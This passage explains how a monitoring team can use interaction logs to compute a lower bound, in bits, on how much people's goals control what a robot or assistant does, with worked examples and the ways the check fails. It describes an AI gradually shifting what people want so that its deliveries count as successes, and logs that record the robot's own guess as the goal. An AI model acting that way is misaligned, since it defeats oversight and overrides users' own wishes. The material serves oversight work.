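Logs can still reveal some losses of control between formal tests. The floor on goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived for this purpose doesn't need a model of how people act. With equally common goals, a monitoring team needs three numbers: how many goals there are, how often people get the one they want, and how many of the goals an interaction satisfies on average. Dividing the last number by the first gives s, the rate at which people would get their goal if outcomes had nothing to do with what they wanted. If h is the actual hit rate, the floor in bits is

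h log₂(h/s) + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/(1 − s))

With four goals and an average of one satisfied per interaction, s is 0.25. If the hit rate is 90%, the first term is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or 1.66, and the second is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.75), or −0.29. The floor is their sum, about 1.37 bits out of the 2 bits needed to identify one goal in four. By the chain of bounds, people's actions must have had at least that much influence on what happened. If the 90% comes from only a hundred interactions, the true hit rate could easily be 84%, which lowers the floor to about 1.1 bits.

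The average number of goals satisfied matters because a robot can reach a high hit rate by satisfying several goals at once. If each interaction satisfied two of the four goals, s would be 0.5 and the same hit rate would guarantee only 0.53 bits. People might be happy with such a robot, so a low floor is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that they have lost control.

The formula can mislead if used carelessly. Suppose the fixed arm serves a population in which 95% want A. Its hit rate is 95%, so if the team assumes that A and B are equally common, the formula gives a floor of 0.71 bits even though the joystick does nothing. Weighting the goals by how often people want them raises s to 0.95 and correctly lowers the floor to zero. The formula also gives a positive floor for the swapped joystick, because wrong cups also reveal the goal. A team should therefore treat the floor as evidence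 of control only when the hit rate is above s.

The team also needs a source other than the robot's own guess to learn what people wanted. If the log records that guess as the goal and the robot always delivers it, the hit rate will be 100% regardless of what people wanted. Asking a random sample of users before the robot acts avoids this problem. Asking them afterwards is riskier because their stated intentions may have changed. In Yang's experiment, only eleven of the people who sent the substituted letter gave cancellation as their final intention. A survey at that point would have counted few failures, although the letter was wrong for everyone who had asked for a cancellation.

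Even a careful log leaves out goals that nobody thought to list, goals that people gave up on because the robot never delivered them, and users who stopped using the robot. It doesn't show whether the stop button works if nobody has pressed it, or how much effort people needed to get their cups. A rare goal can also fail every time without much effect on the overall hit rate, so the team needs a separate rate for each goal, as in the test before launch.

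The check is weakest when the robot has changed what people want. If a robot arm has gradually led someone to want A instead of B, every delivery of A counts as a success. Repeating the test with assigned goals would show whether that person could still get B if they tried, but not whether their wishes had shifted. To find that out, a team could introduce the robot later in some randomly chosen households and compare what people in the two groups ask for when no robot is present.
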